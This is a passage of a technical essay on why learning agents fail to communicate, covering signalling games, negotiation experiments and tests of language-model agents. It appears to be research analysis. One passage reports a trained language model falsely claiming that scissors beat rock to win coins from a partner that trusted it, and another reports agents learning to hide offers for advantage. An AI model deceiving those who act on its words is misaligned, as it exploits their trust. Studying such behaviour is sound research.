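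Agents that move away from informing can cycle instead of falling silent. Suppose k is −1 and the listener reads X as "A". The speaker does best by sending X in state B, so s falls below zero. The listener then does better by reversing its reading, so r also falls below zero, and the speaker's best response is to switch back. If both follow their slopes exactly, s² + r² stays constant, so the pair circles around silence without reaching it. With ordinary finite steps, the circle widens until the policies hit their limits.

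These cycles are possible because the agents can attach any meaning to either symbol. If the rules fix what a message means, and the speaker can withhold it but not falsify it, the speaker cannot switch to a reversed code. A speaker that discloses the state with probability q then gives its listener a success rate of (1 + q)/2. At k = −1 the speaker earns (1 − q)/2, which is highest at q = 0. The listener has no reason to misread a message that is always true, so q = 0 remains the speaker's best choice and it stays silent.

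Even with fixed meanings, the cycles can return if the speaker can falsify its messages, because the listener may start to discount them.

### Replacing the listener

The speaker's signal is kr/2, so k has no effect on it while r is zero. To test k directly, the experimenter should make r large and hold it there. To do this, the experimenter trains a new listener with a scripted speaker that reports truthfully, freezes the listener, and then trains the silent speaker with it on the speaker's original reward.

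Freezing the listener also makes the problem easier to learn, because the speaker then has an ordinary single-agent problem. Garrido-Merchán explains that treating other agents as part of the environment is correct when their policies are fixed, but not when they are learning. The figures below assume r = 0.8.

| Speaker's interest k | Reward when silent | Reward when truthful | Reward with the code reversed | Speaker should move towards |
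|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | informing |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | informing, more slowly |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | nothing in particular |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | misleading |

If the speaker moves towards informing, its reward supports sharing with this kind of listener, and its earlier silence was probably a failure to learn. If it moves towards the reversed code, it has a motive to conceal. Mutual information can't distinguish the two directions, because a speaker that always lies scores one full bit, just like one that always tells the truth. The experimenter therefore needs to track s itself, measured against the code the listener knows, together with the speaker's reward.

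If the speaker's behaviour doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the speaker may be indifferent or unable to learn. A control run that gives the speaker the listener's reward and changes nothing else can separate these explanations. If the speaker still doesn't inform the listener, it may be unable to observe the relevant fact or use the channel, or it may have almost stopped exploring. A speaker that sends Y once in a thousand rounds gets an update about 250 times smaller than one that sends it half the time, so it makes sense to also run the test with a freshly initialised message output. On a channel that allows withholding but not lying, a speaker with opposed interests that is already silent won't change its behaviour either. The experimenter can start this speaker from a policy of disclosure and see whether it begins to withhold.

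The new listener should also have the same reward as the old one. A speaker that learned to keep quiet with a listener that exploited it may well inform one that treats it fairly.

If the speaker is not retrained with the new listener, a low success rate can make a speaker with a good private code look incompetent. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) describes pairs that coordinated perfectly although the two agents interpreted the signals differently. When a third agent joined, the group could not return to optimal behaviour.

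Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, measured how large this effect can be. A simulated drone saw which of four sectors held a goal, and a ground vehicle had to drive there. Pairs from the same training run succeeded 98.0% of the time, while pairs from different runs succeeded 14.4% of the time. The best relabelling of the symbols they could construct left at least 77% of the gap between these rates.

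### What happened when a speaker got a competent listener

Chauhan and Bera also ran an experiment similar to the listener-replacement test. Two robot arms held a bar and had to carry it to one of four targets. Only one arm's agent was given the target, and the other couldn't observe the bar or its partner's hand. The informed agent could send one of four symbols at each decision, which was enough to identify the target. Each condition had 25 random seeds.

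| Condition | Average success |
|---|---|
| No messages | 0.494 |
| Learned speaker, both agents starting from scratch | 0.562 |
| Learned speaker, starting with a trained listener | 0.857 |
| Scripted speaker | 0.936 |

A pair starting from scratch did no better than silence, within the margin of error. The channel wasn't too small, since the scripted speaker used the same four symbols. When the speaker started with a listener that already understood the scripted code, success improved on 16 seeds, fell on 2 and stayed the same on 7.

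The two agents shared a reward, so the experiment tests only the first row of the table of interests, where the result matched the prediction. However, the experiment changed more than the listener. The new run also started with both agents' movement skills and the network that estimated future reward, all taken from the trained run, and its 15 million steps came on top of 15 million earlier ones. Chauhan and Bera acknowledge that these advantages inflate the gain of 0.295. They argue that the diagnosis doesn't depend on the size of the gain, because the warm-started agents show that four symbols can support a good code and that the code survives further training. They conclude that the step that failed was discovering the code.

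That argument seems right, but it doesn't show why the agents failed to discover the code. Two agents that can barely move a bar get little reward for a correct message, so they might have found the code later, once they could move the bar well. A run that started with agents that had the movement skills, but with a listener that ignored messages, would help to test this explanation.

Changing the learning method produced mixed results. One older method of training discrete messages reached 0.691, clearly above silence but well below the scripted speaker. Another reached 0.486. A centralised critic, which uses information from both agents to estimate future reward during training, didn't help (0.531 over 11 seeds).

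### Paying agents to signal or to listen

If each agent waits for the other, giving either one a separate reason to use the channel should help its partner learn. Bachrach and colleagues tested this by adding two biases to the training objective. The signalling bias rewards the speaker for using varied messages overall while keeping them fairly predictable from what it has seen. It aims for a moderate amount of remaining randomness, because training went poorly when the target was zero. The listening bias rewards the listener when the messages change its action probabilities. Neither bias specifies what a message should mean. In the notation of the two-state game, the signalling bias pushes s away from zero, and the listening bias does the same for r.

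In the first task, the speaker saw a picture of a handwritten digit and chose one of 20 messages. The listener saw another digit and had to name the sum of the two. In Treasure Hunt, one agent could locate treasure in a set of tunnels but never reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search for it. In both tasks, the two agents received the same reward. A run of the digit task counted as good if its final reward exceeded 0.2, where 0.1 is the best possible without messages. A Treasure Hunt run counted as good if its final reward exceeded 13, the highest in 50 runs without communication.

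| Training | Good runs, digits | Good runs, Treasure Hunt | Average reward, Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening bias | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling bias | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both biases | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

Each row summarises 50 runs per task, so the large differences are unlikely to be due to luck. Bachrach and colleagues also measured the learning signals directly in the digit task. "Speaker power" is the reward with the best possible speaker for the current listener, minus the reward with a speaker that sends random messages. "Listener power" is the reward of the best listener for the current speaker, minus that of the best listener without messages. In the two-state game these would be |r|/2 and |s|/2. Without a bias, both stayed low throughout training. With the listening bias, speaker power rose first and listener power followed. With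 the signalling bias, listener power rose first. This is good evidence that each agent had failed to learn because the other had not yet learned.

Both quantities help in examining a silent pair. If the best possible speaker could earn no more reward with the current listener than a random speaker could, the speaker's silence is not evidence about its interests.

A reward for influencing the listener, modeled on that of Jaques and colleagues, didn't help in either task. In the digit task, none of the 50 runs was good. Garrido-Merchán observes that if the listener ignores every message, all messages have zero influence, so the reward doesn't favor any of them. Bachrach and colleagues add that even with a responsive listener, the most influential messages may have nothing to do with what the speaker has seen.

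The signalling and listening biases have limits too. In Treasure Hunt, many pairs settled on a poor code, in which the informed agent reported on only one tunnel. *Learning to Ground Decentralized Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2022) reports that the biases were ineffective when agents had rich sensory observations. In the drone task, where seven published methods all learned to communicate, Chauhan and Bera measured 0.931 with the biases and 0.983 with their own channel. Because the biases don't always work, agents that stay silent with them may still have failed to learn a signal.

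More recent methods give messages some content before any reward depends on them. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021), each agent learns to compress its observations so that it can reconstruct them, and sends the compressed version, so the agents only have to learn to listen. In *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023), each agent learns an encoding by comparing the messages it sends with those it receives.

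All of these methods can make a speaker informative whether or not it gains from informing. To find out whether it gains, one would have to remove what the method added once the agents have a code, then continue training on the original reward. The code should last if k is positive, and the speaker should abandon or reverse it if k is negative.

### When the channel itself is hard to find

Some channels work only in certain places. Two satellites, for example, may need a clear line of sight. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023) studies this with a maze. The speaker and listener are in separate rooms. The listener must leave by one of two exits, and only the speaker knows which is correct. The speaker can send "hint up" or "hint down", but a hint arrives only if both agents are in working phone booths. The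 speaker's room also contains two decoy booths. An episode lasts at most 20 steps, and both agents earn 1 for the correct exit and −0.5 for the wrong one, so guessing earns 0.25 on average.

Before the agents share a code, the average reward is 0.25 whether or not a hint arrives, so reaching the booths brings no extra reward. This is a problem of credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions led to a later reward. If each agent happened to be in its booth 5% of the time, independently of the other, hints could get through only 0.25% of the time. The listener could learn from those rare hints only if they were consistent enough.

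| Method | Found the working booth | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | No | 0.25 |
| Off-belief learning | No | 0.25 |
| QMIX | No | 0.25 |
| MAA2C | No | 0.25 |
| Reward for social influence | No | 0.25 |
| Two-stage method of Lo and colleagues | Yes, by the shortest route | Well above 0.25 |

Q-learning estimates the future reward of each action. Off-belief learning trains agents not to read conventions into one another's actions. QMIX and MAA2C use information about the whole environment during training, and their failure fits the later result with the centralised critic and the robot arms.

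The successful method first helps the speaker find the channel. It gives the speaker a bonus in places where its actions can change what the listener observes, and discourages it from preferring either hint. The agents then develop a code using a technique that passes learning signals through the messages, from listener to speaker. When Lo and colleagues removed either the bonus or this technique, reward fell back to the guessing level.

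The experiment used only four seeds, and the method needs a simulator that can calculate the effect of each action. Still, the experiment shows that a speaker can go through 80,000 training episodes without sending a useful hint, despite having every incentive to send one. Replacing the listener with one that waits in its booth and obeys hints would remove much of the difficulty, but the speaker would still have to find its own booth. A failure to find it would suggest poor exploration more than concealment.

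### When agents cannot see who helped them

Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied help in a task that has no deliberate messages but poses the same credit assignment problem. Two agents in a small grid each have a locked door, but they share one key. An agent earns a reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one if both doors open. To earn the larger reward, the first agent must drop the key after using it. The second agent receives no sign that its partner had the key and left it, so Malenfant and Richards call the act a hidden gift.

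An agent gains nothing by keeping the key once its door is open. Yet with every standard algorithm tested, including QMIX and methods with centralised critics, the trained agents opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Some learned to open their own door and then almost never dropped the key. Others ended up avoiding the key or never letting go of it. An observer could easily mistake this for hoarding, but the agents were giving up the larger reward.

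Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't solve the problem. Telling them their own last action did, but only for agents trained by a plain policy-gradient method in the REINFORCE family. Those agents then did much better than random, though their success varied greatly. When Malenfant and Richards gave them their last eight actions in scrambled order, success fell almost to zero. The agents evidently needed to connect the eventual reward with dropping the key.

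The choice of algorithm also mattered. Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that limits the size of each update, kept failing even when they could see their last action. Chauhan and Bera used PPO in all their experiments, and they say the most important gap in their work is that they didn't test other learning algorithms. Their speakers might have done better with a different one.

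An extra reward for dropping the key after using it sped up learning, while a penalty for holding the key led agents to avoid it altogether. Giving agents only the joint reward severely reduced success, even though it removed any competing incentive. In longer runs of 26,000 episodes, the agents that saw their last action reached fairly high success. Correcting for how the joint reward depends on learning made their results steadier.

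When a speaker agent doesn't communicate, an easy first step is to add its own last message to its input and retrain it. The reward stays the same, so if the agent starts to share information, it was silent before because it couldn't remember what it had sent.

### Longer training, more seeds and a warm start

Longer training can show that an early conclusion was wrong. In Chauhan and Bera's experiments, speakers effectively used a single symbol for about the first two million steps, and one channel that appeared to have failed at 0.38 reached 0.98 by 13 million. If a speaker starts to share and earns more than it did in silence, its reward can support sharing. Continued silence is much weaker evidence about the reward. The agents in the phone booth maze had no conflict of interest, yet training settled on guessing.

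Running more seeds shows how much the outcome depends on luck. In Treasure Hunt, 28% of the runs without a bias succeeded, so the reward evidently didn't rule out communication in the others. The experimenter should still check that the speaker itself gained in the successful runs.

Even many silent runs are weak evidence that the agents have a motive to stay silent. If agents find a code in one run in twenty, there is about a 60% chance that ten runs will all be silent, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a success. In the digit task, all 50 runs without a bias failed, but all 50 runs with both biases and the same game reward succeeded.

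In a warm start, the experimenter first trains both agents on a working code, so they don't have to find one themselves, then restores their ordinary rewards and lets both continue learning. In the two-state game, a perfect code lasts if k is positive, because any departure from it lowers each agent's reward. At k = −1, the speaker immediately gains by departing from it. A code that lasts therefore suggests that the agents had failed to communicate because they hadn't found one. The experimenter should still compare the speaker's reward with its no-communication baseline, since telling the truth may be the best response to a listener that acts on its messages, even if the speaker would earn more when ignored.

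A code may break down because the speaker has a motive to conceal, but a large entropy bonus or noisy updates can also destroy a code that benefits both agents. Repeating the warm start with a shared reward helps to tell these causes apart. If the code lasts under the shared reward but breaks down under the original rewards, the conflict of interest is the likely cause.

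## Making speech easy and seeing whether the agent speaks

An experimenter can provide a channel whose messages have a fixed meaning, instead of giving the agents a code as in a warm start, and leave each agent to decide only whether to use it. A speaker that was silent because it never found a code should now start to inform its partner. Noukhovitch and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2021 on Cao and colleagues' negotiation game, whose selfish agents had become a standard example of learners that don't talk.

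### The negotiation game

Two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with at most five of each. Each agent privately learns what one item of each type is worth to it, from 0 to 10 points. The agents take turns. On its turn, an agent either accepts its partner's latest offer, which ends the game, or makes a new offer. If time runs out before either accepts, both earn nothing.

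Lazaridou and Baroni describe this game as a multi-turn version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If both agents knew that play stopped after turn ten, the last two turns would amount to an ultimatum game. The second mover could only accept or refuse on turn ten, so the first mover could make a miserly offer on turn nine. Drawing the number of turns at random, from four to ten, makes this advantage harder to exploit.

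Cao and colleagues trained agents in four settings. The agents could see each other's offers, exchange strings of arbitrary symbols, do both, or do neither. The agents made offers in every setting, because the game can't end in a deal without an offer. When offers were hidden, an agent had to accept or refuse them without seeing them.

The researchers also varied the reward. Selfish agents earned the value of their own items, while reward-sharing agents each earned the total for the pair. The dispute is mostly about the two settings without visible offers:

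| Reward | Free symbols | No channel |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Shared | 0.99 | 0.95 |

These are fractions of the highest total the pair could earn, which requires giving each item to the agent that values it more. Selfish agents did no better with symbols than without, and mostly repeated a single symbol. They could negotiate fairly when they saw each other's offers, so they could use information from a partner in that form.

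### What the scores mean

A score of 0.75 is only slightly better than an agent pair would get by dividing the items without regard to their values. If values are equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, an item is worth on average 5 to a given agent and 6.82 to whichever of the two values it more. Giving every item to one agent, or dividing the items by lottery, therefore earns on average 5/6.82, or about 0.73, of the best total.

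A single agent can do much better with the same private information if it cares about the total. Suppose it keeps items worth more than 5 to it and leaves its partner the rest. It keeps an item with probability 5/11, at an average value of 8, and leaves it with probability 6/11, at an average value of 5 to the partner. The expected total is 6.36 per item.

| Rule, with no messages | Share of the best total |
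|---|---|
| One agent takes everything | 0.73 |
| One agent takes everything except items worthless to it | 0.80 |
| One agent takes only items worth more than 5 to it | 0.93 |

(These are ratios of average totals. Averaging the fraction game by game would change them slightly.)

The selfish agents' joint scores of 0.75 and 0.77 lie between those of the two greedy rules, so they are consistent with one agent taking nearly everything. They are also consistent with a more even division made with little regard for which agent values what. The joint score alone can't distinguish the two.

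Without a channel, the reward-sharing agents reach 0.95, close to the 0.93 that one considerate agent can achieve alone. The small excess may come from timing. Lazaridou and Baroni note that agents in this game can pass information through the number of turns they take, whatever they say. Even in the "no channel" setting, an agent that accepts at once tells its partner something different from one that holds out for several turns.

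The shared reward accounts for most of the improvement in the table. Talking reward-sharing agents score 0.22 higher than silent selfish agents, and 0.18 of that gap appears without any messages. Symbols add the remaining 0.04. This is most of what information could still add, because silent reward-sharing agents were only 0.05 short of the maximum. Even these agents therefore had little to gain by finding a code.

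### The case that selfish agents have no use for talk

Cao and colleagues took their results to suggest that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. The argument for this is stronger than a comparison of scores alone. The selfish and reward-sharing agents had different rewards but the same symbols and the same kind of network. The reward-sharing agents learned to use the symbols, so the channel was large enough and could be learned.

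In theory, selfish agents also have reason to distrust symbols in this game. An agent that wants more cherries gains by exaggerating how much it values them. It isn't bound by what it says, and its partner never learns the true values. If listeners expect exaggeration, the pair ends up babbling. Cao and colleagues conjectured that the lack of repeated play contributed, since an agent that doesn't connect one game with the next can't punish a lie later.

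In their 2020 review of the field, Lazaridou and Baroni took the experiment as support for the game theory of cheap talk. They pointed to similar failures in work by Jaques and colleagues, where self-interested agents also didn't benefit from an ordinary message channel.

But the theory allows that agents can sometimes communicate even when their interests differ. Negotiators are in much the same position as Wolitzky's seller, who can credibly say which of two goods is better. A claim to want everything doesn't help the listener, but an agent that would give up cherries to get peppers has some reason to say so.

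The reward also affects how easily agents find a code, because a speaker's learning signal weakens as its interests move away from the listener's. Switching from shared to selfish rewards therefore changes both the motive for talking and the difficulty of learning to talk, so comparing the two rewards can't show which change kept the selfish agents silent.

### A reproduction with an awkward result

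An independent attempt to rebuild the experiment also makes it harder to blame selfishness alone. ASAPP Research's *emergent-comms-negotiation* (2017), a public code repository from a software company's research group, reproduces the game from the version of the paper then under review. With reward-sharing agents, it got these scores:

| Setting | Cao and colleagues | ASAPP Research |
|---|---|---|
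| Free symbols only | 0.99 | about 0.83, with high variance |
| No channel | 0.95 | at least 0.90, still rising |
| Offers and symbols | not compared here | about 0.96 |

In the reproduction, agents that shared rewards did worse with free symbols than with no channel. If that is typical, the benefit in the one condition where symbols clearly helped is fragile, and agents with identical interests can also fail to use symbols. Noukhovitch and colleagues also had trouble replicating one of the original conditions.

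The entropy bonus had an even larger effect. ASAPP Research first trained selfish agents with the settings it had used for reward-sharing agents. With both offers and symbols visible, they scored about 0.25. It then cut the bonus on the decision to accept an offer from 0.5 to 0.05, and the bonus on offers from 0.01 to 0.005. The score rose to at least 0.80 and was still rising when the run was recorded. An engineer who saw only the first run could have blamed selfishness for a failure that came largely from these two settings.

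The repository reports very few runs, and some scores come from runs that were still improving. It also has no results for selfish agents with only symbols or with no channel, so it doesn't test the comparison behind the original conclusion. It is useful as a warning about the reward-sharing control, because when agents that share rewards don't reliably learn the code, silence between selfish agents can't be attributed entirely to their incentives.

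### Replacing the symbols with a mask

Noukhovitch and colleagues removed the need for agents to learn a code. Each agent still made an offer on each turn, but instead of sending free symbols, it chose whether to mask the offer or let its partner see it.

A visible offer is a grounded and binding message, so the agents don't have to learn its meaning and the speaker can't falsify it. The agents also don't have to wait for each other to learn. A network with random weights will typically leave a mask open some of the time, so the listener sees real offers early in training and can learn that some are better than others.

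The second mover now learned to show its offers, but the first mover learned to hide all of its own. This suggests that difficulty was not the whole explanation, since otherwise both agents should have revealed their offers.

The two agents were the same kind of learner and had the same mask, so an inability to use the channel does not by itself explain the first mover's silence. The agents differed in what each stood to gain from its place in the order of play.

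### Why hiding pays the first mover

When neither agent can see offers, the first mover does very well. An invented pool makes the reason easier to follow. It contains three peppers, three cherries and one strawberry:

| Value of one item | Pepper | Cherry | Strawberry |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the first mover | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| To the second mover | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The best division gives the first mover the peppers, worth 6 to it, and the second mover everything else, worth 7, for a total of 13. Suppose that offers are invisible and the first mover claims every item it values. If the second mover accepts, the first mover earns 9 and the second mover gets only a strawberry, worth 1. The total is then 10, or 0.77 of the best.

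The second mover can't tell this offer from a generous one, so it has to accept greedy and generous offers at the same rate. A first mover that gave away its cherries would lose 3 points and be no more likely to get a deal, so training pushes first movers towards greedy hidden offers.

Once the first mover has stopped accepting offers, the second mover can't get its own offer accepted by refusing. Refusing only uses up the remaining time, so the second mover does better to accept a strawberry than to end up with nothing. The pair then stays in a stable arrangement where the first mover claims nearly everything and the second mover takes what remains.

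The reverse arrangement would also be stable, with the second mover making the greedy offers. The order of play probably explains why training tends to settle on the first mover's version. Suppose that early in training each agent accepts whatever is on the table half the time. The first mover's opening offer succeeds with probability 1/2. Its next offer succeeds only if both agents have refused once and the second mover then accepts, which has probability 1/8. In a long game its chances add up to

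1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3,

compared with 1/3 for the second mover's offers. The first mover's greedy offers therefore earn rewards twice as often, and it has less occasion to learn to accept.

If the first mover showed its offers, it could lose this advantage, because the second mover could learn to refuse the greedy offer and wait for a better one. If the pair moved to the best division, the first mover would get 6 instead of 9, and the second mover would get 7 instead of 1. The first mover would lose even though the total would rise from 10 to 13, so it will learn to hide its offers during training.

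The second mover, by contrast, has little to lose by showing its offer and might get a deal better than a strawberry. The first mover has no reason to stop holding out if the offer is hidden, but it might stop if it can see that the offer leaves it enough.

A mask lets an agent withhold its offer but not lie about it. Under the unravelling argument, the second mover should infer that a hidden offer is greedy, because a first mover with a generous offer would have shown it. That inference is correct in this game, but it doesn't help the second mover. Even if it knows that the hidden offer leaves it only 1, it does better by accepting than by refusing and getting 0.

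### Changing what happens without a deal

The outcome when the agents fail to agree is therefore an obvious thing to change. Noukhovitch and colleagues changed the rule for how the game ends but left the agents' interests partly opposed. Under the new rule, both agents benefited from communication and communicated.

The same invented pool shows how a change of this kind can reverse the first mover's incentive. Let each agent receive 3 points if time runs out, instead of nothing:

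| Outcome | First mover | Second mover |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the hidden greedy offer | 9 | 1 |
| No agreement | 3 | 3 |
| Accepting a visible offer of the best division | 6 | 7 |

The second mover now refuses hidden offers, because it expects 1 from them and can have 3 by waiting. The first mover can no longer get 9. It can either take 3 without a deal or show an offer worth more than 3 to its partner. That offer can still favor the first mover, which could keep the peppers and one cherry, worth 7 to it, and leave two cherries and the strawberry, worth 5 to its partner. Both agents gain from a visible offer, although they still prefer different ones.

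Designers can use this remedy without making either agent care about the other's reward, but they can set the payment for no agreement too high. If it were 8 each in the example, the first mover could do better than 8 only by claiming all the peppers and cherries. The second mover would refuse, so the agents would stop making deals. The payment has to be high enough that the second mover can turn down a bad hidden offer, but low enough that both agents still want a deal.

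Changing the payoff rule gives stronger evidence about why an agent hides than the mask does by itself. A first mover that always hides might have drifted into hiding for reasons unrelated to reward, or its mask output might have got stuck. Both explanations become much less likely when the same kind of learner opens the same kind of mask after the payoffs change.

### How far the result reaches

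The masked game shows that an agent can benefit from learning to stay silent. It doesn't show an agent refusing to share when sharing would have made it better off too. In the original game, visible offers helped the pair as a whole and the second mover but hurt the first mover. When the rule change made communication good for both agents, both communicated. Noukhovitch and colleagues also conclude that communication emerges in this game only when both agents benefit.

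The experiment also doesn't fully explain the silence with free symbols. The second mover chose to reveal when it had a mask, but it too was silent with symbols. That silence may have come from the difficulty of establishing a code, or from a first mover that had no reason to listen. The first mover's silence with symbols could have had the same causes. Its motive to conceal would then never have come into play, because there was no code in which to reveal anything. The two agents in a silent pair may well be silent for different reasons.

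The mask also reveals only an agent's offer, whereas symbols could have described its private values too. An agent might be willing to show what it will accept but still prefer to hide how much it values the cherries. And since a masked offer is truthful and binding, the test can't show whether agents avoid symbols because a code is hard to invent or because messages can be false. An experimenter could separate these causes by adding a third channel, whose messages have fixed meanings but can be false. If agents use the mask but abandon this channel, the problem is a lack of trust in the messages.

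The test is easy to apply to other silent agents, as long as one also checks the payoffs directly. In a negotiation, this means training with the masks fixed in each of the four combinations: neither agent's offers visible, only the first mover's, only the second mover's, and both. Comparing each agent's reward across these combinations shows whether opening its mask helps or hurts it, given what its partner reveals. If an agent hides its offers when it would earn more reward by revealing them, it still has a learning problem, even on an easy channel.

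The experiments used small networks and few random seeds, and learned behaviour in these games varies a lot from run to run, so the exact scores are less trustworthy than the pattern of who reveals and who hides. *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* (2021) offers some support from a different setting. It studied learners that could choose whether to communicate, in games where each outcome brings several kinds of reward. The self-interested learners came to communicate, with results similar to those when they had no choice.

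### Later versions of the game

Later researchers have changed the negotiation game in ways that test a different assumption, that poor joint results come from missing information. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) made both agents' values public and had them submit a single pair of simultaneous claims. If an agent claims p units of an item and its partner claims p′, each from 0 to 5, the agent earns

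p · v / max(5, p + p′),

where v is the item's value to it. A higher claim never reduces an agent's own share, so ordinary selfish learners claim as much as possible of everything. They end up splitting items that one of them hardly wants.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found the same behaviour in language models trained on a text version with hats, books and balls. Greedy pairs earned 82.5 each, roughly 65% of the best possible result, although neither agent had any information to withhold. A low joint score is therefore evidence of withheld information only if forcing the agents to share information has been shown to raise it.

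The same researchers built a game called Trust-and-Split, in which the agents have something to hide. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other agent values each at 1. Each agent sends one message in ordinary language, and then both claim coins under a similar rule. If they shared their hands and gave all the coins to the winner, the winner would earn 100 and the loser 0, so each agent would average 50 over many rounds.

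Models trained on their own rewards told each other their hands honestly, and then each claimed all ten coins. Each got five, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, so the average was 27.5. This is almost the reverse of the original silent pair. The honest messages didn't affect the outcome, because a listener that always claims ten coins doesn't need to know anybody's hand. Honesty didn't lower the speaker's reward either, and the models probably learned the habit in their earlier training.

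The agent was less honest when its listener acted on what it said. Piche and colleagues trained a model against a fixed partner, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, which adjusted its claims to what it heard. The trained model sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock and asked for the coins on that basis, and its partner went along with it. An agent's honesty towards a listener that ignores it is therefore a poor guide to what it will say when its words have an effect.

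Language models, which start with a shared language and don't need to invent a code, can still benefit from talking when their interests conflict. Under the most competitive conditions in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, talking raised the joint efficiency of negotiations from 18.0% to 63.2% and the share of rounds in which pairs reached the best joint outcome from 7.5% to 33.0%. The silent baseline had only four games for each combination of model and conditions.

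Sharing rewards worked as well in Trust-and-Split as it had for Cao and colleagues. Models trained on the sum of both rewards earned 49.9 each, almost the maximum of 50. But when Piche and colleagues paired them with models trained only on their own rewards, they earned 17.5 and their partners 50.6. The reward-sharing models had learned to report honestly and give up the coins to whoever valued them more, and they kept doing so with a partner that took everything.

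## Testing language-model agents

Language models already share a language, so the lack of one can't explain their silence. A silent agent may, for example, have lost track of who asked for what, or tried to send the information in a format the system rejects.

In most of the experiments below, the models were not trained on the game they played. The payoffs were numbers in a prompt, so the models can't have learned from that game that silence earned more. Habits from earlier training are a more likely cause of any refusal to communicate. For example, a model trained on many negotiations may start to bargain whenever a prompt describes several agents that need things from each other.

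Language-model agents also take less computation to test, because the experimenter doesn't have to retrain them. The experimenter can instead rewrite the prompt, put the missing facts directly into the listener's prompt, or have a program do part of an agent's work.

### Ten agents with nothing to lose by sharing

In a game by Yadav and colleagues, ten copies of one model play 20 rounds as employees of an invented company. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a region's market data, and each agent starts with its own set. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces. A sender neither gains nor loses by sharing information. The researchers had a program take over part of the work in this game.

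On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times. A public directory lists which agent holds each piece. Sending is free, and the sender keeps its own copy. A completed task adds $10,000 to the revenue of the agent that submits it. An agent can also send a false value, which halves the revenue from the recipient's task and leaves the sender's revenue unchanged.

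The prompt tells every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate with the others. The best policy is simply to request every missing piece, answer every request truthfully, and submit each task as soon as its pieces are available. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each can complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this policy averaged 204.

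Yadav and colleagues ran eight models five times each. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro came closest to the program, with 161 tasks completed. OpenAI's o3 completed only 34, while o3-mini, a smaller and weaker model, completed 103. Across the eight models, the number of tasks completed had almost no correlation (r = 0.16) with general ability, as measured by user ratings on a public comparison site. But with so few models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship in either direction is still possible.

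The claim that senders gain nothing by withholding also assumes that the other agents don't react. Over 20 rounds, an agent could gain by replying only to agents that had sent it something, if the others accepted this. A selfish agent might therefore have a reason to bargain, although these agents had instructions to serve the group.

### Automating one side of the exchange

A low score can mean that agents don't send what others need, or that they don't request and submit properly. To tell these failures apart, Yadav and colleagues added two conditions. In one, the system requests every missing piece from its listed holders in every round, and the agents decide whether to send it. In the other, the system answers every request truthfully, and the agents decide what to request. The agents submit their own tasks in both conditions.

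The scores below are percentages of the program's 204 tasks.

| Model | Baseline | Sending automated | Requests automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 94.9 | 15.2 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 92.1 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 95.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 14.4 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 75.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 25.6 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 80.3 | 90.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 89.2 | 99.1 |

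Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini fail mainly by not cooperating. These models come close to the maximum when the system sends for them, but stay below 20% when they have to answer requests themselves. Gemini-2.5-Flash, by contrast, answers requests well but is poor at requesting what it needs.

### What else the automated requests may measure

The results for o3-mini don't fit this explanation well. At baseline, its agents answered 94.6% of requests, which doesn't suggest they were unwilling to share. But when the system made the requests for them, their score fell from 50.4% to 17.2%. If agents remain equally willing to send, extra requests should help the group or make no difference.

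The more detailed figures show that something besides sending went wrong. Each cell gives the baseline first and then the result with requests automated. (The share of requests answered can exceed 100% because it includes pieces that agents sent without a request.)

| Model | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94.6% → 76.5% | 95.4% → 60.7% | 103 → 35 |
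| GPT-5-mini | 45.4% → 65.0% | 95.1% → 70.5% | 79 → 38 |
| o3 | 60.1% → 61.7% | 44.6% → 42.6% | 34 → 31 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 108.1% → 95.9% | 99.8% → 96.2% | 161 → 202 |

GPT-5-mini's agents answered a larger share of requests than before but completed half as many tasks. The agents of all three low-scoring models also failed to submit many tasks for which they already held every piece. Withholding can't explain these failures, and even a selfish agent has no reason to delay, since submitting a ready task raises its own revenue as well as the group's. When the system did the sending, o3's agents submitted every ready task, so they were evidently able to do it but often didn't when they also had to handle incoming requests.

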